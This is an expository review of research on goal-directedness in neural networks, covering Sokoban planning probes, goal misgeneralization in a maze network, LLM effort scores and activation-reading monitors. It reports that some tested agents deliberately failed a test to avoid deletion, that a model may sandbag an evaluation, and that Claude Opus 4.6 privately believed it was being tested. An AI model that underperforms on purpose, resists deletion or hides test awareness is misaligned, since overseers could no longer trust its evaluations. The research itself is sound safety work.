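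The network seems to plan by marking routes on a map rather than by storing a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the player's move one to ten steps ahead, and probes that read a whole layer did only modestly better than probes that read the board.

### Watching a plan form

By probing the activations after every tick, Bush and colleagues could draw the routes as they developed. Some routes grew forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets until they met, and several grew at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it often examines fewer positions than a single search from one end. In some levels, two boxes had routes to the same target before one switched to another target. When the researchers added a wall across a route, a new route formed around it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the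 old route sometimes stayed.

Much of this evidence consists of drawings of levels the researchers built for the purpose. The effect of extra thinking time is easier to measure. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the routes then predicted the player's later moves more accurately. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the solve rate of a network of this design rises by 4.7% if it sees the opening position ten times before it moves.

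The clearest test used levels with a corridor. One box stands beside a target at the entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. This increase fits a search that starts at the far end and works back, which should take longer in a longer corridor. A rule of thumb like "don't block entrances" should take about the same time at any length.

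### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network uses the routes that the probes read, Bush and colleagues changed them. If $g_{x,y}$ stands for the 32 numbers in one square and $w_k$ for the weights with which the probe recognises answer $k$, the change is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to every square of the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

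| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random numbers of a similar size worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely from one set to the next, so some of the effect may come from just disturbing the short route. In a further experiment, the network failed all 200 levels of another set with corridors when it had no thinking time. When Bush and colleagues marked the entrance as a square the player would step onto, or marked the first box for a push out of the way, the network could solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Disturbance is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it is much less likely to solve a puzzle than to knock a player off its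 route.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the same research question and a trained network, but withheld the findings. The teams rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11. They did best at probing, had more trouble with interventions, and missed the bidirectional search. Decoding a plan from a network therefore seems easier to automate than showing how the plan affects the network's behavior.

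### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered a separately trained network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and 59 of these contain parts of routes. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had kept from the previous move, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

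The weights between the channels show how a route develops. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and start a short piece of route beside each. Others extend each piece one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight. Walls produce negative activations, and the same weights pass these back along the route and erase it, so another can replace it. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one prevails.

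Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps. In a level where a route had run into a wall, they made the negative activations positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections through which the directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

They also compared channels with probes on 10,000 moves by trying to make the network choose a different move. Changing the channels for boxes worked in 86.3% of cases, and using a probe for boxes worked in 82.5%. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely happen to vary with the route. (Bush and colleagues' success rates for the player were much higher, probably because their levels offered a second route that also led to a solution.)

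Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a kind of internal optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described before anyone had a clear example. The evidence for search is good, because the network develops alternative routes and discards the ones that fail. The definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is less clear that the network has one. The strength of a route works somewhat like a score, since targets raise it, walls lower it and the network takes the strongest one. But the training reward also penalised every move, and the channels that represent routes do not measure their length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first, so its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search and not from a stored objective.

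### A stored plan or a state that settles

One can describe the same network as storing a plan, checking it and following it, or as a dynamical system. In the second description, the board starts a pattern of activity that spreads, with versions of it competing until one remains, and the next move depends on how far this process has gone. Extra thinking time helps because it lets the activity settle further. Beer and Williams had to imagine a constant input to find their network's attractors. In Sokoban, the input actually is constant while the player stands still. Two competing directions on a square resemble Beer and Williams's two attractors, one for catching and one for avoiding.

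*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) gives some support to the dynamical description. It applies Bush and colleagues' probes to other recurrent Sokoban networks and finds that a four-layer network starts with a more complete route than a two-layer one. The two-layer network catches up over the next few moves and solves almost as many levels. But the activity does not always settle. When Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board, routes between boxes and targets still formed, but in some levels they disappeared many moves later, which the researchers could not explain.

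The representational and dynamical descriptions suggest different interventions. To redirect the player, Bush and colleagues needed to know which activations stand for "never" and which square they belong to, so their method comes from the representational description. Taufeeque and colleagues used the timing of the search to make the network take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, after which a network trained on boards 10 squares wide solved a level 40 squares wide. Describing the plan only as a stored map would have given no reason to try either intervention. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found which weights to change by first working out what the channels stood for, so in practice they needed the representational description too.

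### The network that went to the corner

A network may plan for an outcome its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a real version of the maze network that heads for red objects. They trained a network to find cheese in mazes whose walls varied, but always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the network went to the corner instead. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Hubinger with the idea for such a task.

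Watching the network in training could not have revealed whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner, because both required the same moves in every training maze, as with the doors and red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' example. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. A network has misgeneralized if it earns little reward in the new conditions, but describing it as an agent with a goal still predicts its path better than describing it as a device.

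Psychologists use a similar change to distinguish goals from habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that they may move the water in a maze and see whether a rat with little training stops going to the old place. If it does, they take this as evidence that it had a goal. The network kept going to the old place, so by this test it was acting out of habit. But a habit like "left, right, right" would not get it through a maze it had never seen. It could find the corner in new mazes, which is the reason to say that it had a goal, though not the intended one.

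More varied training reduces the problem. In a similar game, the network had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this habit. In the maze, the network kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over a fairly large area.

### Looking for the cheese inside the network

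In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the upper right 5 by 5 squares. About halfway through the network they found 11 channels, out of 128, that are active where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes, and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

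By raising a single activation out of 32,768, Mini and colleagues could often make the network go to the matching part of the maze instead of the cheese. This worked best for places near the path to the corner. In small mazes without cheese, the average probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track it.

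Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but one could also call them beliefs about where the cheese is. If someone tells a hungry friend that the cheese is in the cellar, the friend goes somewhere else but still wants cheese. Another of their experiments also fits the belief interpretation. When they subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations, the network often behaved as if it could not see the cheese. Adding the same difference did not make the network seek cheese more, although one might expect it to if the change had strengthened a desire.

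A network's goal is easier to separate from such beliefs when the network receives the goal as an input. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes such an agent, which heads for the nearest region whose internal encoding resembles that of its goal, even when a shorter path leads to the goal itself.

In the maze study, the channels marked the cheese even in parts of the maze where it had not been in training. This showed, as behaviour alone could not, that the network did not go to the corner simply because it couldn't recognise cheese elsewhere.

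### Several goals without one utility function

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings influence which one it pursues.

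One can always write a utility function that fits the network's behavior, such as "cheese when it is close, otherwise the corner". A more informative hypothesis is that the network values both places and weighs each against the number of steps needed to reach it. If so, straight-line distance should not matter once the number of steps is known, because nearby cheese behind a wall can still take many steps to reach. But Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. They suggest that nearby cheese activates the goal of reaching it, much as the smell of a bakery can make someone want bread.

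If this is right, the network has no fixed ranking of outcomes, and it probably lacks the stable mechanism for trading off goals that Shea requires. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the prediction was wrong in 17.6% of mazes, and explaining those cases better might reveal a simpler rule. Langosco and colleagues found another kind of disunity in the coin game. The part of the network that chooses moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimates future reward had learned to favour a location.

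A network with several goals can be competent and dangerous without being a unified agent. Having several goals also makes a network harder to test, because a test in which the cheese is always nearby won't reveal that the network also has the goal of reaching the corner.

### Intervention as a general test

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for a 2026 ICLR workshop, proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal. The tests would cover systems ranging from simple dynamical systems to organisms and language models.

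The two game-playing networks would give different results. The Sokoban network keeps its routes from one move to the next, and it plays much worse when researchers erase them. The maze network keeps no activations between moves, so whatever makes the cheese or the corner attractive is in its weights. It locates the cheese again in every new image, and an edit to its activations lasts only while researchers keep applying it.

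To test for stabilisation, one would change the stored information once and see whether the system restores it. Bush and colleagues' experiments can't show whether the Sokoban network does this, because the team marked the short route as "never" again at every move. The original plan might have come back if they had stopped.

A thermostat would pass at least the storage test, since its dial stores a target temperature and turning the dial changes the thermostat's behavior as expected.

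In any such test, it is hard to know exactly what the stored information is about. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the problem of how finely to state a goal also affects studies of a network's internals. A channel that is active wherever there is cheese might respond to anything yellow. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Finding the channel that marked the line would not have revealed this without also showing the network a gem.

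Reading a network's plan can give warning before harm occurs, since a Sokoban route is often visible before the first push. Reading its goal can be falsely reassuring. Someone who examined the maze network before release, found 11 channels that track the cheese, and changed one of them to send the network wherever they liked could easily have concluded that it was looking for cheese. Yet it failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues knew to ask about the corner because Langosco and colleagues had already watched networks go there.

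## Language models stacking blocks and crossing grids

Researchers had to work out the maze network's goal, but a language model is usually given its goal in a sentence, such as "build the tallest tower you can". If it then builds a short tower, it may lack the skill to build a taller one, or have the skill and not use it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the score MacDermott and colleagues proposed, would be low in both cases.

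Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two cases by measuring how much of its own ability a model uses. Their score is

$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ is the result on the task, such as the height of a tower, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many attempts. The model's actual policy is $\pi$, $\pi_0$ picks actions at random, and $\pi_c^*$ is the best policy open to a system with the model's capabilities $c$. A model that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

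Suppose there are four blocks, 10, 9, 7 and 6 cm high, and the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The best tower is 19 cm high, and two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 16 cm on average. One model can measure blocks well enough to average 18.8 cm, but its towers average only 18.1 cm. Its score is

$$\frac{18.1 - 16}{18.8 - 16} = 0.75$$

Another model measures so inaccurately that its towers could average at most 17.2 cm. It reaches that average, so it scores 1 even though its towers are shorter than the first model's.

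Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that correcting for ability in this way might deal with their examples of a stone that can't move and a mouse that falls into a black hole whatever it does. But in both cases the best behaviour and random behaviour give the same result, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

### Measuring effort with blocks

In the experiments, each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model typed an action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another, and a program returned the result. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model could measure a block any number of times. With one measurement each, a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block will appear in the wrong order about one time in five, but averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than one time in a hundred.

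Everitt and colleagues used four tasks, and tested separately the abilities that each one needs:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
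| Plan and execute | Do the same, and build the towers move by move | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

To find out how tall a tower a model could build, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors over many runs. They then simulated the tower task by adding errors from this record to the true heights of a set of blocks and choosing the two that seemed tallest. The average tower height over 10,000 simulations was what they would expect from a model that measured as carefully in the tower task as it did when it only had to measure.

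The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo), two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and three from Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on tasks that involved measuring was small enough to be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and noted that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

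These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the program's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, although anyone could run the same tests on those systems.

The scores reflected something other than skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In a further test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. This test gave a similar order, except among the Gemini models.

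Encouragement helped only somewhat. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when its instructions told it to "really go for it", and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Everitt and colleagues report that even the encouraged model was far from what it could have achieved. (This is hard to square with their main results, where the same model's shortfall on the same task might have been chance.)

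### Whether the shortfall is a lack of effort

A model might do worse on a larger task because it loses track in the longer conversation. Everitt and colleagues tested this by giving the Gemini models one instruction at a time in a single conversation, first to measure each block and then to build. The models mostly did better this way than when they organised the task themselves, so conversation length was not the main problem.

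But leading a model through the steps also removes the need to decide what to do next and when to stop. The researchers reply that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed the right general plan. However, they had to add a hint to three of the four tasks, because the models did not reliably recognise that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect poor organisation rather than a lack of motivation.

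A competing goal could also explain a low score. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare the model to an animal that saves energy while it looks for food. The score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may be strongly pursuing some other goal.

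The score also depends on how hard the model tries in the separate tests. If a model measures every block only once, both when measuring is the whole task and when it isn't, the simulation treats one measurement as the limit of its ability and the model scores 1. The same would happen to a model that held back on purpose. This could happen, since the agents Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes deliberately failed a knowledge test when a high score would lead to their deletion.

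The score is also limited as a warning of danger. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent must be highly goal-directed before it will use unethical means, and that ethical behaviour often requires holding back, as when someone wants to make money but not by fraud. If the result $R$ counts only money, an honest model scores lower than an equally able fraudulent one. A low score could therefore mean that a model is careless or that it is holding back for ethical reasons.

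### Crossing a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem by examining the model's internal representations. A model that moves away from the goal may be unable to reach it, may not be pursuing it, or may be heading for the wrong place because it represents the goal's location incorrectly. Telling these apart requires knowing how the model represents its surroundings.

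Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose activations can be examined because anyone can download its weights. The model received a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It reasoned briefly, chose one move, and then received the updated grid. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from having no interior walls to being full mazes. The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal.

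The model chose correctly 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Walls affected accuracy more than grid size did, lowering it from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference over 300 pairs of grids. A model that had merely learned to favour one direction, such as right, would have done worse on some of these versions.

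The researchers had also planned to hide most of the grid until the model came near it, but dropped the plan because the model kept retracing its steps and walking into dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. Both models' written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly mentioned earlier ones. This looks like another failure to organise a task, which someone using a behavioural score could easily mistake for weak pursuit of the goal.

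### A key with no door

Some grids contained a locked door and a key. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. It could therefore pursue an instrumental goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its incorrect moves went toward the key.

The 75% is less striking than it sounds, because fewer than 3% of moves were incorrect and a random move on a grid will often lead toward the key. In another version, the grid had two equally short routes, one with a key on it, and the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% on the same grids without it, but with about a hundred pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

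Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from games and stories that keys are worth having, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. A simpler explanation is the prompt itself, which included a long description of how keys open doors, with emphasis on having to pick up the key first, and an example grid containing both. A person who had just read it might also take the key in case it mattered. Running the test with a prompt that didn't explain keys would help decide between these explanations.

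### Reading a map from the activations

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. The Sokoban network had a corresponding set of activations for each square of the board, which a probe could read directly. A language model has no such layout, so the probe received the coordinates of a square along with the activations and predicted whether that square was a wall, the goal, the model's own position or empty. Running the probe on every square produced a map of the grid.

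A small neural network used as a probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide. It marked the right square as the goal 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it usually marked several neighbouring squares as well. The square it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even on the largest grids. The probe did worse on walls. The decoded map therefore shows the general direction of the goal but often not the route to it.

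A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, labelled 39.1% of squares correctly on the same 11-square grids. This result doesn't show that the model stores the map in a non-linear form, as Arghal and colleagues conclude, because a linear probe given these inputs couldn't have read the map in any form. It adds a number computed from the activations to one computed from a square's coordinates, so the activations change every square's "goal" score by the same amount and can't make one square more likely than another.

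After the model had reasoned, the neural-network probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the activations away from a general picture of the grid and toward the next move. A separate decoder, trained to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, fits this account:

| What the decoder predicts correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
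|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Random guessing is an easy standard to beat. Routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder that picked up only the rough direction of the goal could get several moves right by predicting the same move each time. The model's move is also usually settled by the end of its reasoning, so a person who read that reasoning would probably predict the move correctly more often than the decoder did. The evidence for a plan several moves long is much weaker here than in the Sokoban network.

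### Whether the map guides the moves

Arghal and colleagues then computed the shortest path on each decoded map and checked whether the model's moves followed it. If the map shows what the model believes, some moves that are mistakes on the real grid should follow the shortest path on the map.

| Width of the grid | Correct on the real grid | Correct on the decoded map | Mistakes that were correct on the decoded map |
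|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves if the grid had matched the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial share of the model's failures come from a wrong or imprecise representation of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

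This is a sensible way to test for goal-directedness, but the figures only weakly support the conclusion. The real grid predicts the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every grid size. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size. In those cases the model seems to have had information about the grid that the probe failed to read. A move can also be right on a wrong map by luck, because in an open area two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal.

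The fit improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal instead of one, which they take as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. But each additional position makes more moves count as correct, so the fit would have improved even if the model had no uncertainty.

Decoding a map also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention, as when Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban network's routes. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the goal or of the model, and copied activations from one run into the other. When they copied a single layer, the chosen move never changed in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but that comes close to showing the model a different grid. They report that this worked only at the text of the grid or at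 the last token before the answer, whereas the map probes read activations at the end of the prompt. The information may be spread over many layers, so that changing one has no effect, or the model may work from the text of the grid and not use the map that the probe found.

A stronger case would require editing the activations so that the decoded map shows the goal in a new place, and finding that the model goes there even though the text is unchanged. Without that result, the experiment shows only that the activations contain rough information about where the goal is, and that the model usually goes there.

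### Training a classifier to recognise goals

Arghal and colleagues knew which goal to look for. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for goal-directedness in general, whatever the goal. They start with two ways of producing a policy. One is to choose an action at random for every state. The other is to invent a reward at random and find a policy that is good at earning it. If a policy is much more likely to come from the second method, it is probably good for something. With equal numbers of policies from each method, the score is

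$$G = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability, estimated by a trained classifier, that a policy came from the second method. A policy with $p = 0.8$ scores 4, and one that could equally well have come from either method scores 1.

They also compare policies trained on dense rewards, which come at almost every step, with those trained on sparse rewards, which come in only a few places. Sparse rewards should force a policy to look further ahead, because the next reward may be many steps away.

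In small artificial worlds with ten states, the classifier could distinguish the two kinds of policy. It relied mostly on whether a policy stayed in the same state, which good policies did less often than random ones. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, Xu and Rivera damaged trained policies by changing 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck driving in loops. The classifiers still rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often the taxi stood still.

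The language-model experiment used copies of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, fine-tuned on solutions to maths problems. Some copies got feedback on every token of a solution and others on a single random token. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their activations. It also worked on copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It placed copies that got feedback on ten tokens between the two groups, although its training data included no such copies.

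This shows that the amount of feedback leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. It doesn't establish that the trace is goal-directedness, because all the copies learned the same task, predicting the text of maths solutions. A copy that gets feedback on one token per solution probably also changes less during fine-tuning, so the classifier might be detecting how much each copy differs from the original model. Xu and Rivera worried about a similar confusion in the taxi game. One could test for it by checking whether the copies with sparse feedback persist longer when something blocks them, or by comparing copies that changed by the same amount.

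Rajcic and Søgaard object to the method itself. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal processes, so a classifier trained to detect a goal in one may not detect it in the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to look for something yellow and reliably end up with cheese. They add that some animals may not represent a goal at all. In recordings from mice, neurons tracked how far the animal had got through a task, which could be enough to guide it to the end.

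To support the objection, they trained up to 1,000 very simple networks on one of two tasks and tested whether a classifier could tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because their classifier read activations instead of weights, and their copies all started from the same model and so shared much of their internal organisation. The objection is stronger when one classifier is used on many different models, because it could fail to find a goal in a new model that pursues its goals in a way not represented in the classifier's training data.

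### Looking inside frontier models

GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-2-7B are small models, and nobody has worked out how a leading model chooses its actions in as much detail as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, but over the past year has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

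One reason for the change at Anthropic is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning about a grid usually revealed its next move, so the decoder added little, but if a model doesn't write out its reasoning, researchers may be able to find it only in the activations.

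A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that doesn't require choosing a property in advance. One copy of the model under study learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, which encourages descriptions that contain a lot of information about the activation.

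Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers examined it with this tool and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. They checked the findings with other methods. In a separate exercise, automated investigators had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and they did better with the tool than without it.

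This partly solves a problem with most of the earlier tests, where someone had to think of the blue door or the corner of the maze before looking for it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a description could help the second copy rebuild an activation and still mislead a human reader. This is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed the additional checks. Like the map of the grid, a description of the activations also doesn't show whether the model acts on what they contain.

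Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less informative, improving and deploying monitors that read activations directly becomes more urgent. Tools that describe activations in words are better suited to detecting a particular thought than to measuring how strongly a model pursues a goal. But a particular thought can change how a behavioural score should be interpreted. If a model had recognised that the block tasks were a test and held back, its score would look like a lack of effort, and only a reading of its activations might distinguish the two.

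## Do language models fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently?

We would expect a language model to repeat the same mistake if it were competently pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend, as the maze network does when it goes to red objects. Mistakes that change from one attempt to the next look more like accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is consistent and how much varies between attempts. They concluded that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, its mistakes are likely to vary.

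Hägele and colleagues start from the claim that language models, before reinforcement learning, "are dynamical systems, but not optimizers". As a model writes, its state follows a path through a huge space of possible states, and predicting the next token doesn't require that path to end anywhere in particular. Developers have to train the model both to act as an optimizer and to aim at what people want. Hägele and colleagues ask which part of this training will be less complete in very capable systems. Models that become good optimizers before they learn the right goals will pursue wrong goals well, while models that learn the right goals first will pursue them badly.

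### When a dynamical system is an optimizer

An optimizer is a dynamical system, because it has a state that changes according to a rule. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposes defining an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint notes that this is very close to a dynamical system with an attractor.

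One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with an estimate $x$ and repeatedly replaces it:

$$x \leftarrow x - s \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

Each step moves $x$ downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x^2$ is 2. With a step size $s$ of 0.05, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If someone overwrites the estimate with 0.5 while the program is running, it returns to 1.41. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The program doesn't recover from every number, although Flint writes as if it did. A small negative number leads to the negative square root instead, and at this step size any number above about 3.5 makes the estimates grow without limit. Flint does say, however, that every optimizing system has a limit beyond which it no longer recovers.

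Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if someone moves one while they are rolling, they come to rest somewhere else. A satellite isn't one either, since it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that has escaped. A tree does qualify, since it grows toward its full size even after someone cuts off a branch. The tree isn't divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, so Flint prefers to ask whether a whole system optimizes rather than which part is the optimizer.

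A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though only weakly. The definition therefore requires neither representations nor self-maintenance, and it covers far more than Hubinger and colleagues' optimizers or the enactive theorists' agents. Flint distinguishes the ball from more impressive systems by degree. Suppose we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The ball will now get there even if someone builds a barrier across the slope. The robot also makes the system easy to retarget, because a tiny change to its memory could make it push the ball uphill, while no tiny change to the valley would do that. (Mini and colleagues retargeted the maze network in this way when they changed a single activation.)

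By this definition, the claim about language models before reinforcement learning is plausible. If someone changes "Paris" to "Rome" in a story such a model is writing, it will carry on in Rome, much as the billiard balls carry on from wherever someone puts them. In contrast, if someone deletes a necessary line from a program that a coding agent has to make pass its tests, a good agent will put the line back or write something equivalent. However, the leading models that Hägele and colleagues tested had already been through reinforcement learning, so their experiments are about how well that training worked, not what models are like without it.

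### Splitting the error

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its separate answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions $q_i$:

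$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

It is 0 if the model never departs from its average behaviour, and 1 if its errors have nothing in common.

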